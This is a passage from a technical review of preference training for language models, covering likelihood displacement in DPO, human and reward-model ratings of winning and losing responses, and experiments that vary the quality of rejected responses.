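The table shows a case where $\rho = 0.8$ and the winner's gradient has length 1. The changes are relative to how much the winner would rise if the step used only the winner's gradient.

| Length of the loser's gradient | Change in the winner | Change in the loser | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.44 | +0.07 | 0.37 |
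| 1.0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | −1.05 | 0.85 |

The gap grows fastest in the last row, where the winner falls. The more similar the gradients' directions are, the closer their lengths must be for the winner to rise while the loser falls. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the loser's gradient can be anywhere from half to twice as long as the winner's, but at 0.95 the lengths must match to within about 5%. The loser's gradient can easily be longer, for instance because the loser has more tokens or because the model finds its tokens less predictable.

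In experiments on models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, the two gradients usually pointed in similar directions. On Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, DPO often lowered the probability of the winning response along with that of the losing one. Objectives that weight the two responses differently can satisfy the condition more often, but they can also overshoot and raise the probability of both. However, according to the paper, keeping the winner's probability steady while lowering the loser's is not always the best outcome.

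### Training on one-word answers

Earlier explanations attributed likelihood displacement to complications such as large datasets, long responses or limited model capacity. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) removed these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the possible answers included "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never".

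The researchers first fine-tuned three open models on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers. To rule out unstable training, they kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during a run, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Preference | Largest fall | Notable gains by answers with a different meaning |
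|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the winner, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to answers that contradicted the winner. In OLMo-1B, five steps of training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 40 percentage points on average.

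These figures record the largest drop between any two moments in a run, not the change from start to finish. In four of the six settings, the drop was temporary, and by step 100 the preferred answer's probability was above its starting value by 18 to 86 points on average. The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 90 points, and by step 100 the model had returned to the preferred answer in a different spelling, with most of the probability on "no" and "No", each with a leading space.

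The early steps still matter because real training may visit each pair only once or a few times. The effect also did not depend on DPO or on the initial fine-tuning. With IPO, which aims for a finite gap, the probability of "Yes" had risen 50 percentage points in OLMo-1B by step 25. When Razin and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability had risen most at step 5 in seven of ten Gemma-2B runs.

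### Why the opposite answer can gain

To predict the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a *hidden embedding*. Every token in its vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its *unembedding*, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings. Whatever the two words have in common cancels out of that difference, including much of the negative meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

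An invented example with two numbers per token shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first number represents negative meaning and the second represents how plain the answer is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 3). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), because their negative meaning cancels out. Adding a tenth of this difference to the hidden embedding raises the logit of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Yes" by 0.6. If the model started at 60% "No", 30% "Yes" and 10% "Never", it now gives "No" 54%, "Yes" 40% and "Never" 6%. "No" is now about nine times as likely as "Never", up from six times, as the loss requires, but it has lost probability to "Yes".

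The example leaves out changes to the tokens' own unembeddings, which help raise the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues include these changes and find that the winner's probability falls faster when its unembedding resembles the loser's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it, so training moved the embedding mostly in directions that barely relate to "No".

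For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the winner's hidden embeddings over all its positions and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the winning response's probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, in which overlap between the responses lowers the winner's probability and the winner's own size counteracts that fall. The full theory multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that may be positive or negative, and the score simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested.

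They tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by an AI judge. From 5,000 comparisons, they formed five subsets of 512, each centered on a different point in the range of scores, and ran one pass of DPO on each subset separately. The ranking of the subsets by CHES score exactly matched the results. Winning responses became more likely in the low-scoring subsets, and the higher a subset's scores were above that, the more the probability of its winners fell. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not identify the pairs that made winners less likely.

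Part of this success may come from response length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long loser adds many positive terms to the score and a long winner subtracts many. The loser was often longer than the winner in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring ones. The test therefore shows that the score predicts which winners will become less probable, but not how much of that prediction comes from similar content.

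### Consequences for acceptable losers

An acceptable loser often shares many features with the winner. Two sound condolence notes both mention the death, express sorrow and avoid asking for anything. A training step that makes the losing note less likely also makes these shared features less likely, which puts downward pressure on the probability of the winner and of good notes that no judge compared. An insult shares fewer features with a good note, so training can suppress it with less effect on the winner's probability.

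This can make narrow losses between good answers riskier than clear wins over bad ones, contrary to what a developer might expect, but similarity and acceptability are different properties. A mathematical solution with one wrong digit is almost identical to the correct one, while a brief note and a long one can be equally kind and have little wording in common. In the running example, where a brief note lost to a longer one, the pair's CHES score would probably be low. Training might well raise the long note's probability and lower the brief one's, even though both are acceptable. Razin and colleagues measured what happened to winners and didn't rate how good the losers were, so their evidence on acceptable losers is indirect.

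When the winner's probability falls, the harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call this displacement *benign* if those responses are as good as the winner, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. If both condolence notes lose probability to a third that is just as considerate, the recipient is no worse off, but if they lose it to a cheerful message of congratulation, training has failed. Almost any displacement is catastrophic for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, while a request with many good answers leaves more room for benign displacement. Displacement can still be catastrophic for such requests. When Razin and colleagues trained models only to refuse unsafe requests, the models started complying with more of them.

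Researchers disagree about where the probability tends to go. Yan and colleagues describe it as scattering at random over unseen responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes it as "squeezing" onto responses the model was already confident about. Ren and Sutherland, who identified the squeezing effect, suggested that it causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues object that in the simplified model behind this suggestion, where the hidden embedding stays fixed, the upward push on the winner always outweighs the squeezing, so the winner's probability never falls. Squeezing could still influence which responses gain probability, even if it doesn't explain why the winner falls. The disagreement matters for acceptable losers because scattered probability could produce odd replies to a request for a condolence note, while concentrated probability would produce the same note again and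 again.

### From small experiments to large training runs

Likelihood displacement also occurs outside toy models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities toward zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue. How often displacement does damage in a full-scale run is much less clear. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

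Razin and colleagues' theory describes the change at a single instant and assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely. In a real model, the embeddings come from shared layers, and training on thousands of other pairs changes those layers before the same pair comes up again. They prove that other pairs can make a winner's probability fall further, for example when the same token wins on one prompt and loses on another. Other pairs can also raise the winner's probability. The net effect depends on the whole dataset, so one can't calculate it from a single pair of condolence notes.

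Model size and the source of the responses may also matter. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and measured the share of solutions that earned full marks from GPT-4. The 13-billion-parameter model's share rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when it trained on pairs it had written itself, but fell to 26.8% with pairs from other sources. The 33-billion-parameter model improved from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own pairs and to 46.6% with the others. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the rejected responses from other sources came from a weaker model, so their quality may have differed. Still, the comparison suggests that an effect in a small model may not be equally strong in a large one.

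Most of these experiments also track the probability of one exact text, which isn't what users ask for. A 200-word condolence note can become a million times less likely while the model writes close paraphrases of it more often. OLMo-1B shifted in a similar way, from "No" to the same word with a space in front. A falling log-probability is therefore weak evidence that a kind of answer has disappeared. To find out whether it has, researchers need to sample responses from the trained model.

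## Human ratings of winners and losers

How much training can penalize acceptable responses for losing a comparison depends on how many such responses the data contain. Counting them requires a comparison to show which response lost and a separate rating to show whether it was acceptable, and few public datasets include both.

### How often losers get good ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people rated two responses to each prompt and then said which was better and by how much. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, introduced in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a 3 means mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and a 2 means partially helpful but missing the user's overall goal. It is therefore reasonable to count a losing response as acceptable if it scored at least 3.

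Three to five people judged each pair, with no option to call the two responses equally good. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. More than half of the pairs were close to a tie. The average rounded to zero in 22% of pairs because the judges disagreed, and in another 33% the winner was only "slightly better".

In the published figures, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and in 45.5% of those the judges still consistently preferred one response. The loser therefore scored as high as the winner in about 12% of all pairs, or 16% of the pairs that had an overall winner. The share of acceptable losers could be lower, since two equal scores may both be 1s, or higher, since a loser with a 3 may have lost to a 4. When judges called the winner "much better", the loser was usually a bad response. The scores in 93% of these pairs differed by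 3 or 4 points, so the loser had at most a 1.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) provides enough data to calculate the minimum share of losing responses that scored above the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale for one small model, Alpaca-7B. People rated about 80% of the model's responses above 4. Without ties, half of all responses would be losers, so even if every response rated 4 or lower had lost, those would be only 40% of the losers, and the other 60% would have scored above 4. Judges called 31% of the pairs equal, however, and if all the low-rated responses were in the remaining pairs, the minimum drops to about 42%. The true share is probably higher, because some low-rated responses must have been paired with each other. But 5 out of 7 is a lenient bar, and generous raters would also produce this result.

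The number of near-ties depends on the judges as well as the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons collected through two companies. One company's verdicts on general, scientific and coding prompts clustered around "better" in both directions, while the other's verdicts on prompts in languages other than English clustered around a tie. The researchers suspect that the first company had trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. For both this dataset and its predecessor, the researchers excluded pairs whose ratings averaged zero from reward model training, which keeps some acceptable responses from being penalized as losers.

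The evidence on UltraFeedback, where an AI judge supplied the ratings, is less direct. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) warns that the dataset's rejected responses may be high quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues scored UltraFeedback and three other general datasets with an independent reward model, which gave the winner the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the original choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. The reward model may also have been wrong, and a loser that outscores a bad winner isn't necessarily good.

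### When judges disagree

Averaging judges' verdicts can hide disagreement between them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments in two datasets. Judges took opposite sides in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one judge who strongly preferred it.

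The researchers then sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors in a response, which some judges may have missed or forgiven, played a part in only 14% and 24%. The two condolence notes are an example of a disagreement over length.

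Three to five judges can give only a rough idea of how people's opinions divide. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people about each item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, and they built it mainly to study how repetitive models' outputs are. For 50 of the prompts, they collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses (18,750 in total) and 25 comparisons of each of ten pairs of responses (12,500 in total). The ratings ran from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning a good response that is relevant, accurate and useful but has minor flaws. In the comparisons, people could call one response much better or slightly better, or call the two similar.

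One prompt asked for a two-sentence advertisement for a mobile car-cleaning service, which many different responses could satisfy. Jiang and colleagues measured how much people disagreed using Shannon entropy. With five options, it is zero when all 25 people choose the same one and 2.32 bits when they spread evenly over all five. The entropies tended to be high, and on some pairs people spread almost evenly. Entropy somewhat overstates the conflict, because people who choose "much better" and "slightly better" for the same response count as disagreeing.

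### How well reward models match people's judgments

Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average judgments with scores from six reward models and from AI judges. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when the model and people put items in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the pairs, the correlation is between the difference in the model's two scores and people's average preference.

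| Model | All 750 responses | 598 of similar quality | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| INF-ORM | 0.399 | 0.266 | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| QRM | 0.332 | 0.204 | 0.054 | −0.003 |
| Skywork | 0.318 | 0.206 | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Nemotron | 0.084 | 0.009 | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o, judging overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.179 |

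Every model agreed less with people when the responses were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and AI judges handle equally good responses poorly, and they worry that training will teach language models to overvalue one of those responses.

However, a correlation falls automatically when the range of quality narrows. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram or two will rank a random group of adults by weight almost perfectly, but it will do badly with a group who all weigh between 70 and 71 kilograms, even though the scale is the same. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If $r$ is the correlation in the full group and $u$ is the spread of the narrower group as a fraction of the original spread, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

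$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

To select responses of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low average ratings. If the averages followed a bell curve, this filter would reduce their spread to about 69% of the original. The six reward models had an average correlation of 0.330 on all the responses, so the range restriction formula gives 0.234 for the filtered ones. The actual average was 0.213, so range restriction accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations. But the real ratings had more extreme values than a bell curve, so the filter probably narrowed the range more than calculated, in which case range restriction would account for even more of the drop.

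Another of their tests supports this. When they kept the 40% of responses with the most similar ratings from the whole pool, the reward models' average correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the selection method. When they instead kept the most similar 40% of responses to each prompt, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. Some prompts drew better responses than others, and the second selection preserves those differences, so the overall range stays wider. Much of the models' agreement with people may therefore come from differences between prompts. If so, the stable correlation doesn't show that the models can judge similar responses to the same prompt.

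Range restriction doesn't explain the low agreement on the full set. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the Nemotron reward model partly on their own comparisons, and it scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Its correlation with people's ratings in Infinity-Chat was only 0.084. This may be partly because a reward model trained on comparisons needn't score responses to different prompts on the same scale. The pairs avoid this problem because both responses answer the same prompt, but Nemotron's correlation on them was still only 0.164. Only one of the five reward models in the table had a correlation above 0.25 on all the pairs.

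Jiang and colleagues also report that models agree less with people on responses that divide the raters, but this result depends on the measure of division. Among the 30 responses whose ratings had the highest entropy, the reward models' average correlation dropped to about −0.07. Among the 30 where the largest share of raters departed from the most common rating, it rose to 0.38. With only 30 responses in each group, either figure could easily be due to chance.

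Correlations also can't show whether a reward model gives two equally good responses very different scores, which matters most for acceptable losers. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring this by training a reward model on the majority's choices in MultiPref and testing it on new pairs. When most judges had called a pair a tie, the model still gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% when judges agreed on a winner. For a public version of Skywork, the figures were 76% and 84%. These figures can't be below 50% because they always describe the higher-scored response, and random errors in the scores push them up. Language models trained on those scores would learn from the errors too.

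Training can greatly magnify such preferences. If two tied responses start out equally likely and beta is 0.1, a 66% preference in the reward model makes the ideal language model favor one of them by about 760 to 1. A 76% preference raises the odds to about 100,000 to 1. When Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on every judge's label instead of the majority's, the average preference on ties fell from 66% to 58%, which corresponds to odds of about 25 to 1.

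### Whether ratings are more trustworthy than comparisons

All of this evidence relies on ratings, which have weaknesses. Raters use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4, and a five-point scale can't record a difference smaller than a point. Bansal and colleagues independently collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses and found that the two methods gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs. The next table covers the 69% of pairs in which the comparison produced a winner.

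| Separate ratings | Share of pairs with a winner |
|---|---|
| Winner rated higher | 40% |
| Both rated the same | 40% |
| Loser rated higher | 21% |

The loser's rating was at least as good as the winner's in about 60% of these pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, the difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. There, the same people rated both responses and then compared them, so they could keep their answers consistent.

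The 41% figure understates how well ratings match comparisons. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and Bansal and colleagues counted each of these as a complete mismatch. But they gave half credit for such cases when they measured how well people agree with one another on comparisons. Under that rule, one judge matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. With the same half credit, ratings and comparisons match 63% of the time, so much of the apparent conflict between the two methods could be ordinary disagreement between people.

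There is also some evidence that comparisons detect differences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues didn't let judges choose a tie, so that they would look for small differences instead of staying neutral. The judges had consistent preferences in almost half of the equally rated pairs, which suggests that many of those differences were real. They also agreed more when comparing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the unfiltered comparisons scored 0.489, while Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 for preferences inferred from the HelpSteer2 ratings. This is a good reason to trust a comparison about which response is better, but not to treat the loser as bad.

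AI judges that compare two responses can also pick a winner when both meet the criterion they were told to apply. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, told four open models to judge only whether responses followed formatting instructions. Both responses in each pair followed all of them, but the researchers had rewritten one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges that compared the responses called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, while judges that scored them separately gave identical scores in 85–93%. In another test, using general conversations, the researchers rewrote the losing response in the same ways without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of the verdicts from comparisons but only 9% of those from separate scores.

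When a response that broke the instructions was made more assertive, AI judges that scored responses separately still reliably preferred the one that followed the instructions, while judges that compared the two did so much less often. This is evidence against the idea that separate scores are stable only because the scale is too coarse to register style. The study didn't test human judges, who may be less easily distracted. Its results suggest that AI judges may agree with each other more when they compare responses because they favor the same irrelevant features.

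## Experiments that vary the quality of the loser

If penalizing good losers does great harm, models trained on better losers should be clearly worse. Researchers can test this by keeping the prompts, winners and training settings fixed and changing only the losers, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* does for models that learn from a stronger one. Several such experiments found little harm, though a few found some.

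Most of these experiments measured results with AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score, or win rate, is the share of comparisons the model wins. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, and the win rates below are length-controlled unless described as raw.

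### Better losers with the same winners

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and ran DPO on different pairings. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%. The table shows averages of three runs.

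| Winner over loser | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best over second-worst | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over middle | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best over second-best | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Second-best over worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Middle over worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Second-worst over worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Using the second-best response as the loser, instead of the worst, lowered performance by 2.9 points on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on Open Assistant 2. Using the second-worst response as the winner, instead of the best, lowered it by 10.7 and 5.7 points, respectively. Pan and colleagues conclude that the winner's quality matters most and the loser's has a limited effect.

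On UltraFeedback, however, each improvement in the losing response slightly lowered scores on AlpacaEval, the knowledge test MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval. The drop could mean that penalizing good responses does some harm, or only that the model learns less from responses that are closer in quality. Scores on tests of mathematics and truthfulness did not decline steadily.

The mathematics offers one reason why the loser might matter so little. Suppose the winners stay fixed but the model being trained writes the losers itself. Because probabilities add up to one, the average gradient over the model's own responses is zero:

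$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Pushing each response down in proportion to how often the model writes it therefore has no effect on average. Pan and colleagues prove that, for a small beta, DPO in this setting is almost the same as fine-tuning on the winners with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the winners.

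With a fixed dataset, the pushes don't cancel in this way. Pan and colleagues show that the change in a response's probability then depends on how often it wins compared with how often it loses, so replacing one set of losers with another changes little if the two sets differ only in responses that rarely win. But the formula from Won and colleagues implies that a response that loses twice as often as it wins becomes about a thousand times rarer at a beta of 0.1, however good it is. The average quality of the output could therefore stay high while short condolence notes nearly disappear.

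In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of both responses in finer steps. They took four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled 200 responses from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models.

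Training usually worked best when the loser scored two standard deviations below the mean, rather than when it was the worst response. Pairing that loser with a winner two standard deviations above the mean brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual pairing of the best response with the worst. The usual pairing reached the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting. If the scores follow a bell curve, a response two standard deviations below the mean is still worse than about 98% of what the model writes, so this result supports using bad losers, though not the very worst.

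Xiao and colleagues recommend a milder loser, the lowest-scoring of five random responses. If scores follow a bell curve, that response is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With the best of 400 responses as the winner, this recipe scored 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the loser was the worst of the same 400.

Their hardest test for acceptable losers paired a winner two standard deviations above the mean with a loser one standard deviation above it, which would beat about 84% of the model's own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.63% with these pairs, but none of the 21 pairings made any of the four models worse than it had been before DPO. When the winner and loser were the two highest-scoring of the seven responses, the training loss stopped falling early. This suggests that the model learned little because it couldn't tell the responses apart, rather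 than that it learned to avoid good answers.

### Pairs with equal scores

Two responses can be close in quality when both are good or when both are bad. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first divided UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three subsets. Their model, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, did worse on AlpacaEval as the gap shrank. They then selected 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high rating and 2,000 in which both had the same low rating, and repeated the training on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

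| Model and measure | Before DPO | Two good responses | Two bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 10.2% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B, raw | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

If penalizing a good response were especially damaging, training on pairs of good responses should have produced the worse models. It did for Llama but not for Mistral, and the differences are small. With 805 questions, a raw win rate near 7% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could easily explain Llama's difference of 1.2 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that higher absolute quality has a slight positive effect, but only the Mistral results support this.

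Llama's fall from 10.2% to 6.3% is harder to attribute to chance, but the penalty on losers may not have caused it. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the UltraFeedback winners without using the losers, the raw win rate fell further, to 1.7%. Imitating these winners apparently hurt this model regardless of how the losers were treated.

Pang and colleagues propose removing the penalty where the evidence for it is weakest. They run DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from largest to smallest, and then fine-tune the model on only the winners of the 7,387 closest pairs. This raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they extended the treatment to the closest half of the dataset, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 3.8%. Removing the penalty from more losers therefore isn't automatically better,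 at least when the model is trained to imitate the winners instead.

### Learning from two weak responses

The strongest argument that a loser's absolute quality needn't matter comes from experiments with poor winners. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes. They first tested this on UltraFeedback pairs written by models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 56.1 after fine-tuning on the winners alone, and 64.5 when trained with DPO on the same pairs instead.

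Geng and colleagues' main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used. Its developers had built a preference dataset from 271,000 prompts, with responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from two small models. They always labeled the larger model's response the winner, so they needed no judge. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and other skills.

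| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the winners | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its winners 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original's winners 4.44. Tülu also improved by 2.1 points when trained on pairs whose winners were written by a model that scored 11.4 points below it.

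In a separate control, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, and its score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the score fell to 63.2. These changes are small, but they suggest that which response is preferred matters, beyond the general effects of more training.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model that answers yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list of numbers $x$, and the student answers yes with probability $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $\theta$ is a list of weights. A better teacher gives the answer $y_c$ and a worse one gives $y_r$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The gradient of the log-probability of an answer $y$ is $(y - p)\,x$, so preferring the better teacher's answer moves the weights in the direction

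$$(y_c - p)\,x - (y_r - p)\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student's own prediction cancels out of the update, so the student learns only from questions on which the teachers disagree. The better teacher is right more often on those questions, so on average the update points partly toward the correct weights. Two teachers who are right 60% and 53% of the time can therefore improve a student who is right 80% of the time, even though imitating either teacher alone could make the student worse.

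The update also contains the teachers' mistakes, which do the most damage when they match the student's. Geng and colleagues prove that such matches are rare when there are many weights, so most pairs of teachers would help. They also find that training has to stop before the student starts learning the teachers' mistakes.

Many of the labels in these datasets would be wrong if "chosen" meant good and "rejected" meant bad. Models still learned something useful from the comparisons because the chosen response was better than the rejected one. The same could hold when both responses are good. For example, a model might learn to be more specific from a comparison that favors a longer condolence note recalling a shared memory over a short note that was also fine.

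However, the direction a model learns from a pair has no built-in stopping point. In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which a response with three such sections beat one with two, though a reader might well accept either. The model then wrote 81.1 per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three sections, the number hardly changed, at 6.1.

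Geng and colleagues also found a case that looks much more like training penalizing good responses because they lost. They built 21 datasets by pairing responses from seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always preferring the larger model's response. Larger gaps in rated quality generally led to larger gains, up to a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. But DPO made Tülu worse when the data preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. Both responses in these pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and both became less likely during training. They suspect that training taught Tülu to suppress good behavior.

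This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that penalizing good losers can hurt, but that penalty doesn't fully explain the result. Pairs in which the 32B model beat the 14B model also had strong losers, and training on them didn't push Tülu below its starting point. The harm may have come from the drop in the winner's probability rather than the loser's.

### When both labels are wrong

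Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B and used DPO to train the larger Nemotron-8B on pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Before DPO, Nemotron-8B solved about 71.1% of the test problems. All four combinations improved on this. The best result was 73.0%, with correct answers preferred to incorrect ones, and the worst was 71.9%, with both answers incorrect.

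Training helped even when the preferred solution was incorrect and the rejected one was correct. On science and other technical questions outside the training data, models trained with correct losers scored slightly lower (56.6% to 56.7%) than those trained with incorrect losers (57.1% to 57.3%).

Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. Other experiments in the paper support this. In one, 5,000 pairs with large differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as the full set of 16,500. But it is hard to see why incorrect solutions would contain the better reasoning on average. If training helps whichever solution is labeled as preferred, some of the gain may come from features shared by all four datasets or from DPO itself. Training on pairs with randomly assigned labels would help separate these explanations.

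Training on pairs of weak responses can also make a model worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from two models that answer questions by searching for information, with the 7B model's response as the winner and the 3B model's as the loser. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. In most of the pairs that the paper examined, across several model families, both final answers were wrong. The winner may still have searched or reasoned better, but readers can't tell from the final answers.

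### Differences unrelated to quality

Two responses usually differ in more than quality, and training can pick up the other differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure how much of the difference within a pair is useful. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high score means a large gain in quality from a small overall change.

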